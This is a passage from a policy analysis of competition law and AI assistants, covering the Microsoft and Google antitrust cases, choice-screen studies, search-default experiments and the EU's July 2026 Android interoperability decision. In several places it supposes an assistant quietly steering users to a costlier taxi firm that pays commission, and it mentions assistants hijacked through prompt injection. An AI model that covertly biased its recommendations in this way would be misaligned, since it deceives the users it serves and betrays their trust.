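Google appealed in January 2026. In February the Justice Department and a group of states also appealed, having got much less than they asked for. Both appeals went to the court that had decided the Microsoft case.

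The order has two large gaps for assistants. It regulates Google's contracts and search data but does not require Google to open screen automation or the wake word to ChatGPT. It also covers the Gemini app, while Apple's agreement with Google is about the models underneath Siri AI. Those models carry Apple's brand, so a rule about distributing Google's app may well not apply to them.

### How long the cases took

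**From the start of each case to its end**

| Case | Start | First decision against the company | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Microsoft | August 1996, Netscape's complaint | April 2000 | November 2002, approval of the settlement | 6 years 3 months |
| EU, Microsoft's media player and servers | December 1998, complaint about servers | March 2004 | September 2007, General Court's judgment | 8 years 9 months |
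| EU, Google Android | April 2015, opening of the investigation | July 2018 | July 2026, Court of Justice's judgment | 11 years 3 months |
| United States v. Google | October 2020, lawsuit | August 2024 | December 2025, final terms, before the appeals | 5 years 2 months |

The European case against Microsoft started with servers, and the Commission added Media Player in 2001, as Directions on Microsoft's *Legal Update* (2001) reported. The dispute over the price of server information continued until 2012.

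Each of these cases lasted more than four years, which was ChatGPT's age in November 2026. The appeal judges in the American Microsoft case remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By the time the Commission fined Google in 2018, people had been choosing phones, apps and search engines under Google's Android contracts for most of a decade. Scott Morton concludes that prevention is far better than a cure, which is a fair reading of the record. But an authority that acts early may regulate to prevent a harm that never occurs, as it would have if it had assumed in 2004 that Media Player would control online video.

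### What carries over to assistants

The finding most relevant to AI assistants is that a platform owner can break the law without blocking its rivals completely. Microsoft argued that anyone could still download Navigator or get it by post. The appeal judges replied that Microsoft had closed off the cheap and effective ways to distribute it, which was enough to break the law. By that reasoning, Google could not defend its treatment of ChatGPT only by pointing out that people can install it from the Play store.

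The judges also protected competitors that had not yet proved themselves. The government had to show only that Navigator was a plausible threat to Windows and that excluding such threats could help preserve a monopoly. It did not have to show that Navigator would have become a real alternative, which nobody could know. A court could apply the same reasoning to an assistant that might one day make people indifferent between Android and the iPhone.

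Under these cases, building a product into an operating system is not wrong in itself. The appeal judges were wary of second-guessing product design, and an assistant gains more from integration than a browser does. But the judges examined each restriction separately and expected specific reasons for it. Microsoft escaped liability for overriding the user's default browser because it named the features that did not work in Navigator. It was held liable for leaving Internet Explorer off the list of programs users could uninstall, because it had offered only general praise of integration. By this standard, Apple might well justify keeping an unvetted assistant away from a user's messages, but it would find its rule on the iPhone's side button harder to defend.

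Google's agreements with phone makers can also limit an assistant's permissions. ByteDance could give Doubao deep access to a phone because ZTE was willing to build that access into the system. An agreement that punishes a manufacturer for selling even one unapproved version of Android would discourage such experiments. The ruling against Google's agreements therefore gives rival assistants in Europe another way to get deep access, if a manufacturer is willing to maintain its own version of Android.

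The XP N case suggests that simply removing the platform owner's product is a poor remedy. A phone without Gemini, at the same price as one with it, would probably sell about as poorly as XP N did. Buyers would lose a useful assistant, and ChatGPT would still be unable to order the taxi.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A browser or a search engine needs a place on the screen and an internet connection. Once Firefox had those, Microsoft's control of Windows hardly affected how well the browser worked. Better distribution alone would do less for ChatGPT, because Google would still control its access to other apps.

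American law offers little help here, because courts are much more willing to strike down a restrictive contract than to make a company share its technology. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with. European law goes further. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to admit an Italian app for electric-car drivers to Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access, provided the owner built the platform for other companies to use as well. The owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. This rule might not cover screen automation, which Google has so far kept for its own services.

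The American appeal judges in the browser case also saw no evidence that switching browsers was any harder than switching breakfast cereals. Switching may be harder with assistants that have built up years of memories about their users.

The largest difference between a browser and an AI assistant is that the assistant's values affect what it tells users. Navigator and Explorer displayed the same newspaper article, so Microsoft's victory over Netscape did not change what people read. The judges in the browser and search cases examined how a product reached its users and whether rivals could reach them too, not the quality or political slant of its answers. A company could obey every order in these cases and still train an assistant that gives bad advice, refuses too many questions or leans to one side in politics.

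*Google Shopping* comes closest to an exception. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own price-comparison service above competitors' in search results, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. As Scott Morton notes, the case established that a company can break European competition law by favouring its own service. That principle might apply if Google ran a taxi company and Gemini always booked that company's cars. It would be much harder to apply if Gemini favoured an independent firm that paid commission, or if training gave Gemini a preference that nobody at Google had intended.

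## Whether choice screens change what people use

A choice screen requires the owner of a new phone or browser to pick a search engine or browser from a list before going any further, instead of starting with a default. Competition authorities in Europe, Russia and Japan have used these screens since 2010, partly because of the cases against Microsoft and Google. The results are the best available guide to how many people would leave Gemini or Siri AI if they had to choose an assistant.

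### The record since 2010

From March 2010 to December 2014, Microsoft showed a list of browsers to European Windows users who had Internet Explorer as their default. According to the web-traffic firm StatCounter, Explorer had about 45% of European browser use when the list appeared and 37.5% in December 2010, when Firefox overtook it. Google's Chrome made most of the gains. But Explorer was also losing share in the United States, where Microsoft did not show the list, so the list cannot explain the whole fall.

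A Microsoft software bug gives a better indication of what the screen did. The bug kept the list from appearing on some computers for 14 months, according to *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. About 15 million people missed the list, and in March 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that the daily downloads it tracked fell by 63% while the list was missing and rose by about 150% once it returned. These are a competitor's own figures, and some people who downloaded Firefox may not have kept it.

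Choice screens had their clearest success in Russia. Google agreed in 2017 to show a search screen on Android phones there, after the Russian competition authority ruled against it. By its own count, Yandex, a Russian search engine, had under 40% of searches on Android in mid-2017 and just over half two years later. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) reports that independent research by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo on the screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey found falls in Google's share ranging from less than 2% to as much as 12%, depending on the country and the screen. They found only small effects in the EU, so the large ones must come from the other two countries. Many Russians already used Yandex on their computers, an advantage that few of Google's rivals have elsewhere.

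In the EU, people who set up a new Android phone from March 2020 chose between Google and three rivals, which had bid for their places in an auction. Google made the places free in 2021 and lengthened the list to as many as 12. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, had forecast that Google could lose 20% of the mobile search market if users were shown such a menu, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). Google's loss in the EU was less than two percentage points, according to ProMarket. The loss was small only partly because few people saw the screen. Data that Google gave the UK's Competition and Markets Authority show that, in every month from April 2020, a large majority of British users who saw the screen chose Google.

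The Digital Markets Act brought new choice screens for search engines and browsers to Europe in March 2024. They cut the shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%, according to comments to the CMA from KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University.

Firefox nevertheless gained substantially, especially on Apple's mobile devices. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares Firefox's daily use in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 countries outside the EU. From the fifteenth month onwards, use on Apple's mobile devices was an estimated 113% higher than it would have been without the screens, and use on Android was 12% higher. The comparison assumes that Firefox use would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, as it roughly had before March 2024. Two of the seven authors work for Mozilla,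 which also supplied the data.

The two findings are compatible because Firefox had a small share of the phone market to begin with. If a browser has 1% of the market and its use grows by 113%, it gains just over one percentage point. That is a large gain for the browser's maker, but it barely changes the leader's share.

Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* gives a more favorable account. It reports that people have chosen Firefox on these screens more than six million times, about once every ten seconds, and that retention is five times higher among people who choose it this way. But one person may see the screen on several devices, so the number of selections may exceed the number of people, and Mozilla does not give the baseline for its retention figure.

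Japan has required choice screens for browsers and search engines under its smartphone law since December 2025, which is too recent to judge their effect fairly. In the EU, Firefox's gain on Apple devices almost doubled between the ninth and fifteenth months after choice screens began, so early Japanese figures would probably understate the effect.

**Choice screens and what followed**

| Screen | Who saw it | What changed |
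|---|---|---|
| Browsers on Windows, Europe, 2010–14 | New and existing users with Explorer as default | Explorer fell from about 45% to 37.5% in 2010, but it was also falling elsewhere |
| Search on Android, Russia, from 2017 | Android users | Yandex rose from under 40% to just over half in two years |
| Search on Android, EU, from 2020 | Buyers of new phones | Google lost less than two percentage points |
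| Search and browsers under the Digital Markets Act, from 2024 | Mostly new devices on Android; existing ones too on iPhones | Google Search and Chrome lost less than 2%; Firefox use rose 113% on Apple devices and 12% on Android |

### Design

Apple's and Google's browser screens follow the same law but reach different numbers of people. Apple showed its screen to everyone who opened Safari after updating an iPhone, and showed it again later to those who still had Safari as their default. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset phones, although owners of its own Pixel phones also saw it. Akesson and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of European smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. They roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by between 33% and 68% among the Android users who saw a screen. Showing it to everyone would therefore have raised the 12% considerably.

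Apple also made its choice screen harder to ignore. In December 2024 it removed the "Not Now" button, made users go through the whole list, and began putting a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place in the bottom row of icons on the home screen. On Android, Chrome usually keeps its place there even when the user picks another browser. Firefox's estimated gain on Apple devices was 12% in the first month, 57% in the ninth and 98% in the thirteenth, a few months after the redesign. The study doesn't separate the effect of the new design from that of showing the screen a second time, so either could explain the later rise.

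The way options are selected for a choice screen can also keep out the ones users prefer, as Google's auction shows. Suppose search engine A earns €10 from each user and 8% of people would choose it, while engine B earns €20 from each user but only 1% would choose it. Under Google's rules, engines paid only when someone picked them, so B could bid up to €20 and A only €10, and B would get the place even though fewer people want it. If engines paid for each appearance on the screen instead, A could bid up to 80 cents and B only 20 cents, so A would get the place.

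The order of the list matters because people tend to favour what they see first. Apple shuffles the browsers for each user, according to its *About the browser choice screen in the EU*. Britain's CMA would have Google list about 12 search engines, choosing some by popularity and others at random, so that little-known ones get a chance without displacing those people are looking for.

Descriptions on a choice screen help people who have heard of only one of the options. The CMA wants each company to supply a short one, and wants Google to explain first what a search engine is, since some people confuse it with a browser. *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023), an experimental study commissioned by Mozilla, found that the order and presentation of the options affect what people choose. However, its participants used a simulated device and did not have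 to use the browser they chose afterwards.

Finally, choice screens can differ in how much of the device they cover. Britain's existing choice screen on Android sets the search engine for the home screen's search box and Chrome's address bar. Circle to Search, a feature for looking up whatever is on the screen, uses Google regardless of the user's choice. People who change their minds later have to go through four to six steps in Chrome and then change the search box separately.

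The CMA warns against judging a choice screen only by how many people switch, because someone who looks at the options and keeps Google has also made a choice. That is fair if the aim is for people to get what they want, but it is less helpful for judging concentration, which depends on how many people end up with the same company, however carefully they chose it.

### Three reasons for staying with a default

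People may stay with Google because they like it best, but there are three other possible reasons. They may never think about their search engine (inattention), they may find changing it a nuisance (a switching cost), or they may underrate the alternative because they have never used it. Market shares don't show which of these reasons apply, and each calls for a different remedy.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed an experiment to separate them. In their model, someone whose default is Google moves to Microsoft's Bing only if they are paying attention and

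perceived quality of Bing − perceived quality of Google > switching cost

When people have to choose a search engine, they no longer keep the default through inattention, and switching takes almost no effort. But having to choose doesn't change what they believe about Bing. Paying them to use Bing for a while can change those beliefs too.

The researchers recruited 2,354 Americans who searched the web on desktop computers. About 96% used Google for most of their searches. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three other groups.

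**What happened to Google users in the experiment**

| Group | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | No change |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Paid them to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | At $10, 58% switched; 33% of those kept Bing |
| Default change | Paid them $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted; among them, Bing still had a 46% share after two months |

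In the first version of the paper, published a year earlier, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimated Bing's gain from active choice at 1.1 percentage points. Either way, the gain is tiny. Nearly everyone who had to choose, with someone guiding them through the settings, kept the search engine they already had.

Using Bing for two weeks changed people's choice of search engine far more than being asked to choose one. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing, 58% accepted, and 33% of those later chose Bing without payment, or about 19% of everyone who received the offer. The 33% figure would probably not hold for everyone, since those who turned down the money presumably liked Google most. Among the people who kept Bing, 66% found it better than expected and 57% had got used to it.

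People in the default-change group could go back to Google after two days, but many didn't. Their use of Bing fell to 66% after a week and 60% after two, and was 46% when the experiment ended. Allcott and colleagues asked those who had stayed why, and 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten or couldn't be bothered to switch back. People can therefore find that they like a default once they have used it, but they can also stay with one they dislike because they don't get around to changing it.

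From these results, the researchers estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and that switching costs are negligible. The typical Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. That 21-cent difference can shift many people because they are nearly indifferent between the two search engines. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%. Others preferred Google so strongly that even $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%.

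A further test casts doubt on whether competition disciplines the owner of a default. For some of the people it had paid to use Bing, the team reversed the order of the ordinary search results, so that the least relevant came first. These people rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The true effect could be as large as nine points. Still, if people put up with reversed search results, a slightly biased taxi recommendation from an AI agent is unlikely to make them switch.

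The experiment's participants had more education and higher incomes than Americans in general, and people who take paid surveys may respond more readily to $10 than other people. The experiment also covered only desktop browsers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone.

### What the model predicts for each remedy

The researchers used their estimates to simulate several remedies for the American desktop market, where they start Bing at 11%.

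**Predicted effects of five changes**

| Change | Effect on market shares | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen in Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Small benefit |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | Bing rises from 11% to 24% | Worth $6 per person a year |
| Bing as the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Costs $73 per person a year |
| Bing as the default first, then a choice screen | Google loses 15 points | About the same as now |
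| Bing gets Google's search and click data | Hardly any change | Hardly any change |

Even with all three obstacles gone, most people would still use Google, so quality, or at least perceived quality, explains much of its lead. But Bing's share would more than double, far more than a choice screen could achieve alone.

Making Bing the default would move the most users but also do the most harm, because many inattentive people would be stuck with a search engine they dislike. The delayed choice screen avoids this by having people use Bing for a time before they choose. Those who prefer Google can then return to it, and others may find that they like Bing. This would be politically difficult, because a regulator would have to pick one company's product and put millions of people on it, most of whom didn't ask for it.

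The prediction about data is the least certain. Using Microsoft's search records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If that is right, the US order requiring Google to share search data may do little for Bing. Data may matter more for assistants, which learn from whole tasks and not just from clicks.

A second experiment should show whether the results hold on phones. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer describe 15 versions of the test, nine of them on iPhones. They use Apple's Shortcuts feature to change the default in Safari automatically. One group sees a list of five search engines, another sees the same list with Google last, and a third sees it without Google. Comparing the first two will show how much order matters on a real phone. The third resembles a forced trial of a rival, and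 a later phase checks whether people stay with what they chose. Data collection is still under way, so the experiment can't yet confirm or contradict the desktop results.

### Strong defaults and weak screens

The evidence on defaults appears contradictory at first. Google expected to lose most of its searches on Apple devices if another search engine became the default there. Yet when researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, about one in a hundred switched to another.

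Google and the researchers were asking different questions. Google estimated what people would do if their default were changed. Some of them would not notice the change, and others would find they liked the new default. The experiment offered an active choice to people who had used Google for years and knew little else. Defaults have power partly because they keep people from trying alternatives, so the old default had already shaped these people's opinions before they saw a choice screen.

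This also explains why the screens had such different results. A screen works best when many people already like an alternative but have not bothered to set it up, as with Yandex in Russia and, on a smaller scale, Firefox. It does little for a company that people don't know. *Regulatory Comments*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group sceptical of such regulation, calls the effects of earlier screens modest and short-lived. The effects on search in Europe were modest, but Firefox's gains were still growing after more than a year.

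If a default is worth this much, companies will pay for it, and the highest bidder may not have the product that suits users best. Suppose a phone model has 100 users and whichever search engine is the default gains 30 of them. If Google earns $10 from each user and a rival earns $6, the default is worth $300 to Google and $180 to the rival. Google can win by paying slightly more than $180, even if the users would have been just as happy with the rival. Chen and Schwartz analyse this kind of bidding in a 2024 paper that Hovenkamp discusses. Most of their analysis leaves out the way search engines improve as more people use them, which matters in this market.

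Hovenkamp's model adds that feature. In it, becoming the default increases a company's share of users by

σ / (2(t − η))

Here σ measures how hard it is to switch, t measures how much users' tastes differ, and η measures how much a service improves with use. If t is 1 and σ is 0.1, being the default gains a service 5% of users when it doesn't learn from them (η = 0), and 25% when it learns a great deal (η = 0.8). So a trivial inconvenience can have a large effect when a service learns from its users. The desktop experiment suggests that η is small for search, at least for learning from click data. Nobody has a comparable estimate for assistants, but if Scott Morton is right about how they learn from conversations, their η could be much larger.

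A default can also help a challenger, so abolishing defaults is not necessarily the answer. Hovenkamp argues that a dominant company that holds the default nearly everywhere usually harms consumers, but a smaller rival that wins it on a few devices can put pressure on the leader and encourage others to enter. He therefore doubts that regulators should require choice screens on every device. Such a requirement might, for example, remove Perplexity's place on Samsung phones, where the company reached people who would probably not have picked it from a list of 12.

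### A screen for assistants

The nearest thing to a choice screen for assistants is a British proposal about search. In January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed that Google show users of Android phones and Chrome a search choice screen at first use and once a year after that. A service could appear only if general search was central to how its maker ran and marketed it. In September, CMA (2026) announced revised proposals that would let AI assistants such as ChatGPT onto the list if they met technical and security requirements. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that users would also be able to try a service for at least a week before settling on it. According to Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, the CMA was still studying the responses on 5 November and expected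 to decide by the end of the year.

Respondents to the consultation disagreed about what an assistant is for. Rijo reports that four of them, including the Guardian Media Group, wanted to leave AI services off the choice screen because the CMA had not included Google's own Gemini assistant in its case against the company. Two thought AI services would fail people who just want to reach a particular website. OpenAI replied that Google's search engine now runs on AI models itself. An anonymous *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* proposed separate screens for search engines and chatbots, on the grounds that people expect different things from them.

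Separate screens would make sense for the taxi errand. Someone who picked ChatGPT on the British screen would get it in the search box and Chrome's address bar. That choice would not assign ChatGPT to the power button or let it read a text message or operate a taxi app. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* records that one publisher asked how the screen would work once assistants moved from the browser to the device.

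A screen for assistants would therefore have to come with or after equal access to system functions. Without that access, a trial period could backfire. The desktop experiment worked because people found Bing better than they had expected. Someone who tries ChatGPT for two weeks on a phone where it can't order a taxi will learn, correctly, that Gemini is more useful there. They would then choose Gemini with more confidence, and Google could cite their choice as proof of Gemini's quality.

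Two weeks may also be too short to judge an assistant. People search many times a day, so they soon discover whether they like a search engine, but they may book a taxi or reschedule an appointment only a few times a month. A fair test would also let people bring their old assistant's memories with them, and take their memories along if they left.

The screen would have to reach existing phones and return from time to time. The Firefox results show how much of the effect is lost when only buyers of new phones see it. Assistants also change, which is another reason to repeat the screen. Someone who picks an assistant in January may be using a different model under the same name by June. The British proposal for a yearly prompt would suit assistants better than search engines, although people who see too many such screens may start tapping whatever makes them go away.

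Unlike Bing, ChatGPT is already well known, and it has more users than Gemini. A choice screen for AI agents could therefore get far more people to switch than the search screens did, as the Russian screen did for Yandex. But if nearly all of them chose ChatGPT, the screen would not disperse control over values. Listing the options in random order would help smaller rivals a little, and trials would help them more.

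Several assistants on a list of 12 could run on the same model, so each entry could show the model maker as well as the brand.

People can learn how good an assistant is by using it, as with what economists call experience goods. Its values are closer to a credence good, such as a mechanic's advice that the brakes need replacing, which customers can't easily judge even afterwards. A user who asks an assistant for a taxi sees which one came, but not which others the assistant passed over or why.

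Suppose that an assistant sends one request in 20 to a more expensive firm that pays commission. A user who books four taxis during a two-week trial has a 19% chance of being sent to that firm at least once, and could notice only by comparing fares. A longer trial would not help much if people don't notice the bias, and most participants in the experiments with writing aids didn't.

A choice screen could help users choose an assistant by the values that its maker knows and can state. Each description could disclose whether the assistant takes commission, carries advertising, and tells users when it refuses a request. A regulator could check these statements. An outside laboratory could also run the same few hundred requests through every assistant on the list and publish how often each refused or favoured a paying firm. Someone ordering a taxi could then avoid an assistant that sells its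 recommendations. But no description could warn them about a preference that the model picked up in training and its maker has never noticed.

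## What the Digital Markets Act requires of Google and Apple

The Digital Markets Act, the EU law behind the newest choice screens for browsers and search engines, could also require one for AI assistants but currently doesn't. It applies to gatekeepers, very large companies that the European Commission has designated, and covers only the services the Commission has listed for each company. Google's and Apple's obligations for Gemini and Siri therefore depend heavily on which of their services are listed.

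### Defaults and choice screens

Article 6(3) of the Act requires a gatekeeper to let people easily uninstall its apps, except those the device needs in order to work, and change default settings that steer them towards its own products. The gatekeeper must also show a choice screen when people first use its search engine, browser or "virtual assistant" (the Act's term for products like Gemini and Siri), but only if the Commission has listed that product.

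According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has eight services listed under the Act, including Android, Google Search, Chrome and the Play store. Apple has four: iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and Safari. Neither list includes an assistant, so neither company has to show a choice screen for one.

The Commission could add Gemini to the list of services the Act covers. The Act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Gemini has a billion monthly users worldwide, so it probably meets the first threshold. Its business users are harder to count, because it is unclear whether a taxi firm becomes one when Gemini books one of its cars. The Commission can also leave a service off the list if the owner shows that it isn't an important gateway, as Microsoft did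 for Bing and Apple did for iMessage.

### Equal access to system functions

Article 6(7) matters more for whether a rival assistant can book a taxi. It requires a gatekeeper with a listed operating system to let other companies use the same hardware and software functions as its own products, free of charge. This covers Android, iOS, iPadOS and Windows, according to a Wolters Kluwer article on the Commission's April draft. The rule applies to the Android functions Gemini uses because Android is listed, even though Gemini isn't. The Mac's operating system isn't listed, so Apple could release Siri AI on Macs in the EU without having to share the functions it uses.

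The one exception allows a gatekeeper to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it justifies them. People disagree about how much this covers. An app that corrupts the phone's settings plainly threatens the system's integrity. It is less clear whether the exception covers an assistant that sends the user's medical history to an advertiser, because this does serious harm without affecting how the phone works.

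The article is too general for Google's engineers to know from it how to open screen automation to ChatGPT. The Commission can fill in the details with a specification decision, which is binding but involves no accusation of lawbreaking and no fine. If the company ignores the decision, the Commission can open a separate case for non-compliance, which can lead to a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

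### The Android decision of July 2026

The Commission opened proceedings on Android in January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April. Companies had until 13 May to comment. Apple commented, although the draft applied only to Google. It had good reason to, since the Commission could later order much the same for the iPhone. The Commission issued its final decision on 16 July.

The decision covers 11 functions, according to the European Commission, from the long press on the home button to running in the background. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 of the 13 in the April draft because it lists access to Google's own apps separately. The Commission now treats that access as part of the function for acting in apps, and names eight Google apps that it covers, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. Both counts drop "proactive suggestions" as a separate item, but rivals will still be able to offer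 unprompted help under "context-aware intelligence". So 11 is the right figure, and the decision keeps nearly all of the draft's subject matter. It may have dropped a broader right in the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), which would have let any app, not only an assistant, contribute suggestions.

Google must give rivals free access that works as well as its own on every make of Android phone. If Gemini needed one tap to get permission to operate the taxi app and ChatGPT needed five screens of settings, Google would be in breach, even though both could eventually get permission. Google must also supply documentation, let developers test their products, and give rivals any new version of a function at the same time as its own services get it.

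Google must deliver most of this with Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year, until 2028, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. The Commission's timetable applies the 2028 date only to this simultaneous listening, although Wolters Kluwer gives it for wake words in general. A user should therefore be able to activate ChatGPT by voice in 2027, though perhaps only by giving up "Hey Google" until the following year.

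**What Google must do under the two decisions of July 2026**

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Start sharing search data, including with chatbots that qualify |
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying other companies' assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the 11 functions, with Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for wake words at once, with Android 19 |

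If Google complies, the taxi errand should work quite differently in Europe by the end of 2027. A user in Lyon could say ChatGPT's wake word with the clinic's message on the screen, and ChatGPT could read the address, open the taxi app in the background and book the ride. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives booking a taxi as an example. The taxi firm could still refuse to let ChatGPT use its app, because the decision binds Google and not the taxi firm.

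The decision does little about the milder forms of bundling. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for that placement. Most people who buy an Android phone in 2027 will presumably still find Gemini preinstalled, but another assistant will have a chance of doing the same jobs.

Google could also achieve equality by taking functions away from Gemini. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) lists, among several possible outcomes, that Google withdraws the built-in Gemini from Android in the EU or reduces it to an ordinary app. It predicts that new AI features will reach Europeans late or never, whatever Google does. Google has not announced a withdrawal, which would mean giving up a strong position with the roughly 60% of European mobile users who have Android. But the Act does not stop a company from withholding a feature from everyone, and Apple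 has already done so with Siri AI.

### Search data for chatbots

On the same day, the Commission decided how Google must share search data. Other search engines can get anonymised records of the kind Google uses to improve its own results, such as what people search for and which links they click. The decision explicitly includes chatbots with a search function. Access to Android's functions is free, but companies will have to pay for the search data, under a formula meant to keep the price fair. Before sharing the data, Google may assess whether a company poses a serious risk to security or data protection.

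This could help an assistant find a taxi firm in an unfamiliar town. Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Bing suggests that the gain may be small, though, and the data would not help the assistant book the taxi.

### Google as the certifier of its rivals

The Commission lets Google restrict five of the 11 functions to companies that pass a certification test: screen automation, direct actions in apps, control of system settings, the central store of app data, and context-aware intelligence. An assistant needs these functions to do things for its user in other apps, and to have enough information to do them well. For example, ChatGPT will need a certificate to book a taxi, but not to respond to a wake word.

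A rival does not need a certificate to receive a continuous feed from the microphone, camera and screen. This is surprising, because the feed picks up other people's words as well as the user's. Google must provide the feed on the same consent conditions that apply to its own services.

According to Wolters Kluwer, an assistant must, among other things, have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" to be certified. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists attack. Google has to turn these conditions into detailed terms, which the Commission says must be objective, concern privacy, security and integrity, and include no further commercial requirements. Each application must get an answer within four weeks, so a company that applies on the first possible day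 should know by the end of May 2027, two months before the functions open.

The Commission says that independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google. But Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints whoever hears appeals. If OpenAI failed the test, it would first have to take its complaint to a body chosen by its competitor. It could also go to the Commission or to a court, but a decision from either could come much too late for a product launch.

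Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant is doing things that can cause users immediate harm. The decision does not specify how strong the evidence has to be. Wolters Kluwer compares this power to Play Protect, Google's system for remotely disabling dangerous apps, which has sometimes flagged harmless ones. Someone needs to be able to cut off a hijacked assistant within minutes, but reinstating an assistant soon enough after a false alarm is a harder problem, because its users may switch to Gemini after a week without it.

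Model updates could cause similar trouble. If every new model needed a new certificate, a company that replaced its model every three months could spend nearly a third of its time waiting for approval, while Google could update Gemini at any time. The conditions apply to other companies' assistants but not to Gemini, even though Google's models were the easiest to fool in hijacking tests.

**How the Android measures changed between April and July 2026**

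| Subject | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadlines | Early 2027 | August 2027, and August 2028 for simultaneous wake words |
| Access to the five restricted functions | No certification scheme | Google may require a certificate |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of five kinds of report | A public version of one kind; the others only if the Commission asks |
| Technical means for opening assistants and acting in apps | Often a specified API | An equivalent result, by a method that Google chooses |

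The change in reporting affects who can catch a breach. Wolters Kluwer uses a political science distinction between police patrols, in which a regulator looks for problems, and fire alarms, in which the people affected report them. With public monthly reports, OpenAI might have noticed in March that screen automation was behind schedule and complained. Now it may find out only when the final report on that function appears, and the Commission will have to do more of the checking.

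Wolters Kluwer also regrets the move away from specified APIs, because outsiders can test whether an API does what its documentation promises. Losing that test makes enforcement harder. But Google could publish a fully documented API that ran at half the speed of Gemini's own connection. A duty to produce an equal result covers that case, if somebody measures the result.

### A different approach from Apple's case

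The Commission was much less accommodating in March 2025, when it issued two specification decisions about the iPhone. The first required Apple to open nine functions to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. An owner of a non-Apple watch, for example, would be able to reply to notifications and see pictures in them. The second required Apple to improve how it handles developers' requests for access to a function, with better documentation, a predictable timetable and a way to settle disputes.

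Wolters Kluwer finds it hard to reconcile the reasoning in the first of these decisions with the Android certificates. In that decision, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that EU lawmakers had considered letting gatekeepers rely on security and data protection but had settled on integrity alone. It also rejected the argument that outsiders deserve less trust just for being outsiders, because nobody can check a gatekeeper's private judgement of whom to trust. Sixteen months later, however, it allowed Google to examine whether a rival developer was reputable.

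The obvious defence is that AI agents are more dangerous than headphones because attackers can hijack them through prompt injection. Wolters Kluwer considers this the likelier explanation for the change, and it is a sensible reason to have a test.

The integrity argument fits some of the five functions better than others. A hijacked assistant that changes system settings or takes control of other apps threatens the phone's integrity on almost any reading of the word. The main danger with the central store of app data is that private information leaks, and the Commission said in 2025 that data protection was not a separate justification. The Commission will have to explain either why a leak counts as damage to the system or why it has changed its position.

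The danger is also no reason for Google to choose the body that hears appeals against its decisions. The Commission could have appointed that body itself, or left certification to bodies that don't need Google's approval.

Google's security chiefs, Kleidermacher and Liderman, complain instead that users can bypass the vetting. If they are right, people could still use an assistant that Google had rejected, and Google would have less control than Wolters Kluwer fears. How much less would depend on how easy the bypass was to find. If only programmers could find the setting, Google would still control which assistants nearly everyone else could use.

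### The dispute over Siri AI

Apple and the Commission give conflicting accounts of why iPhones in the EU don't have Siri AI. In its June statement, Apple said that it had designed a safe way to comply, the Trusted System Agent, through which a rival assistant would send its requests to other apps. Apple had also offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing this intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to the statement, the Commission "did not agree to any of Apple's proposals" and was insisting on an extreme interpretation of the law that would give any assistant direct access to private data from the first day.

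Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, discussed Siri AI's index of the user's content in an interview with the French site Numerama. According to Pixel Envy, Apple suggested that advertisers would use AI to get at this information if Europe forced the company to open it up.

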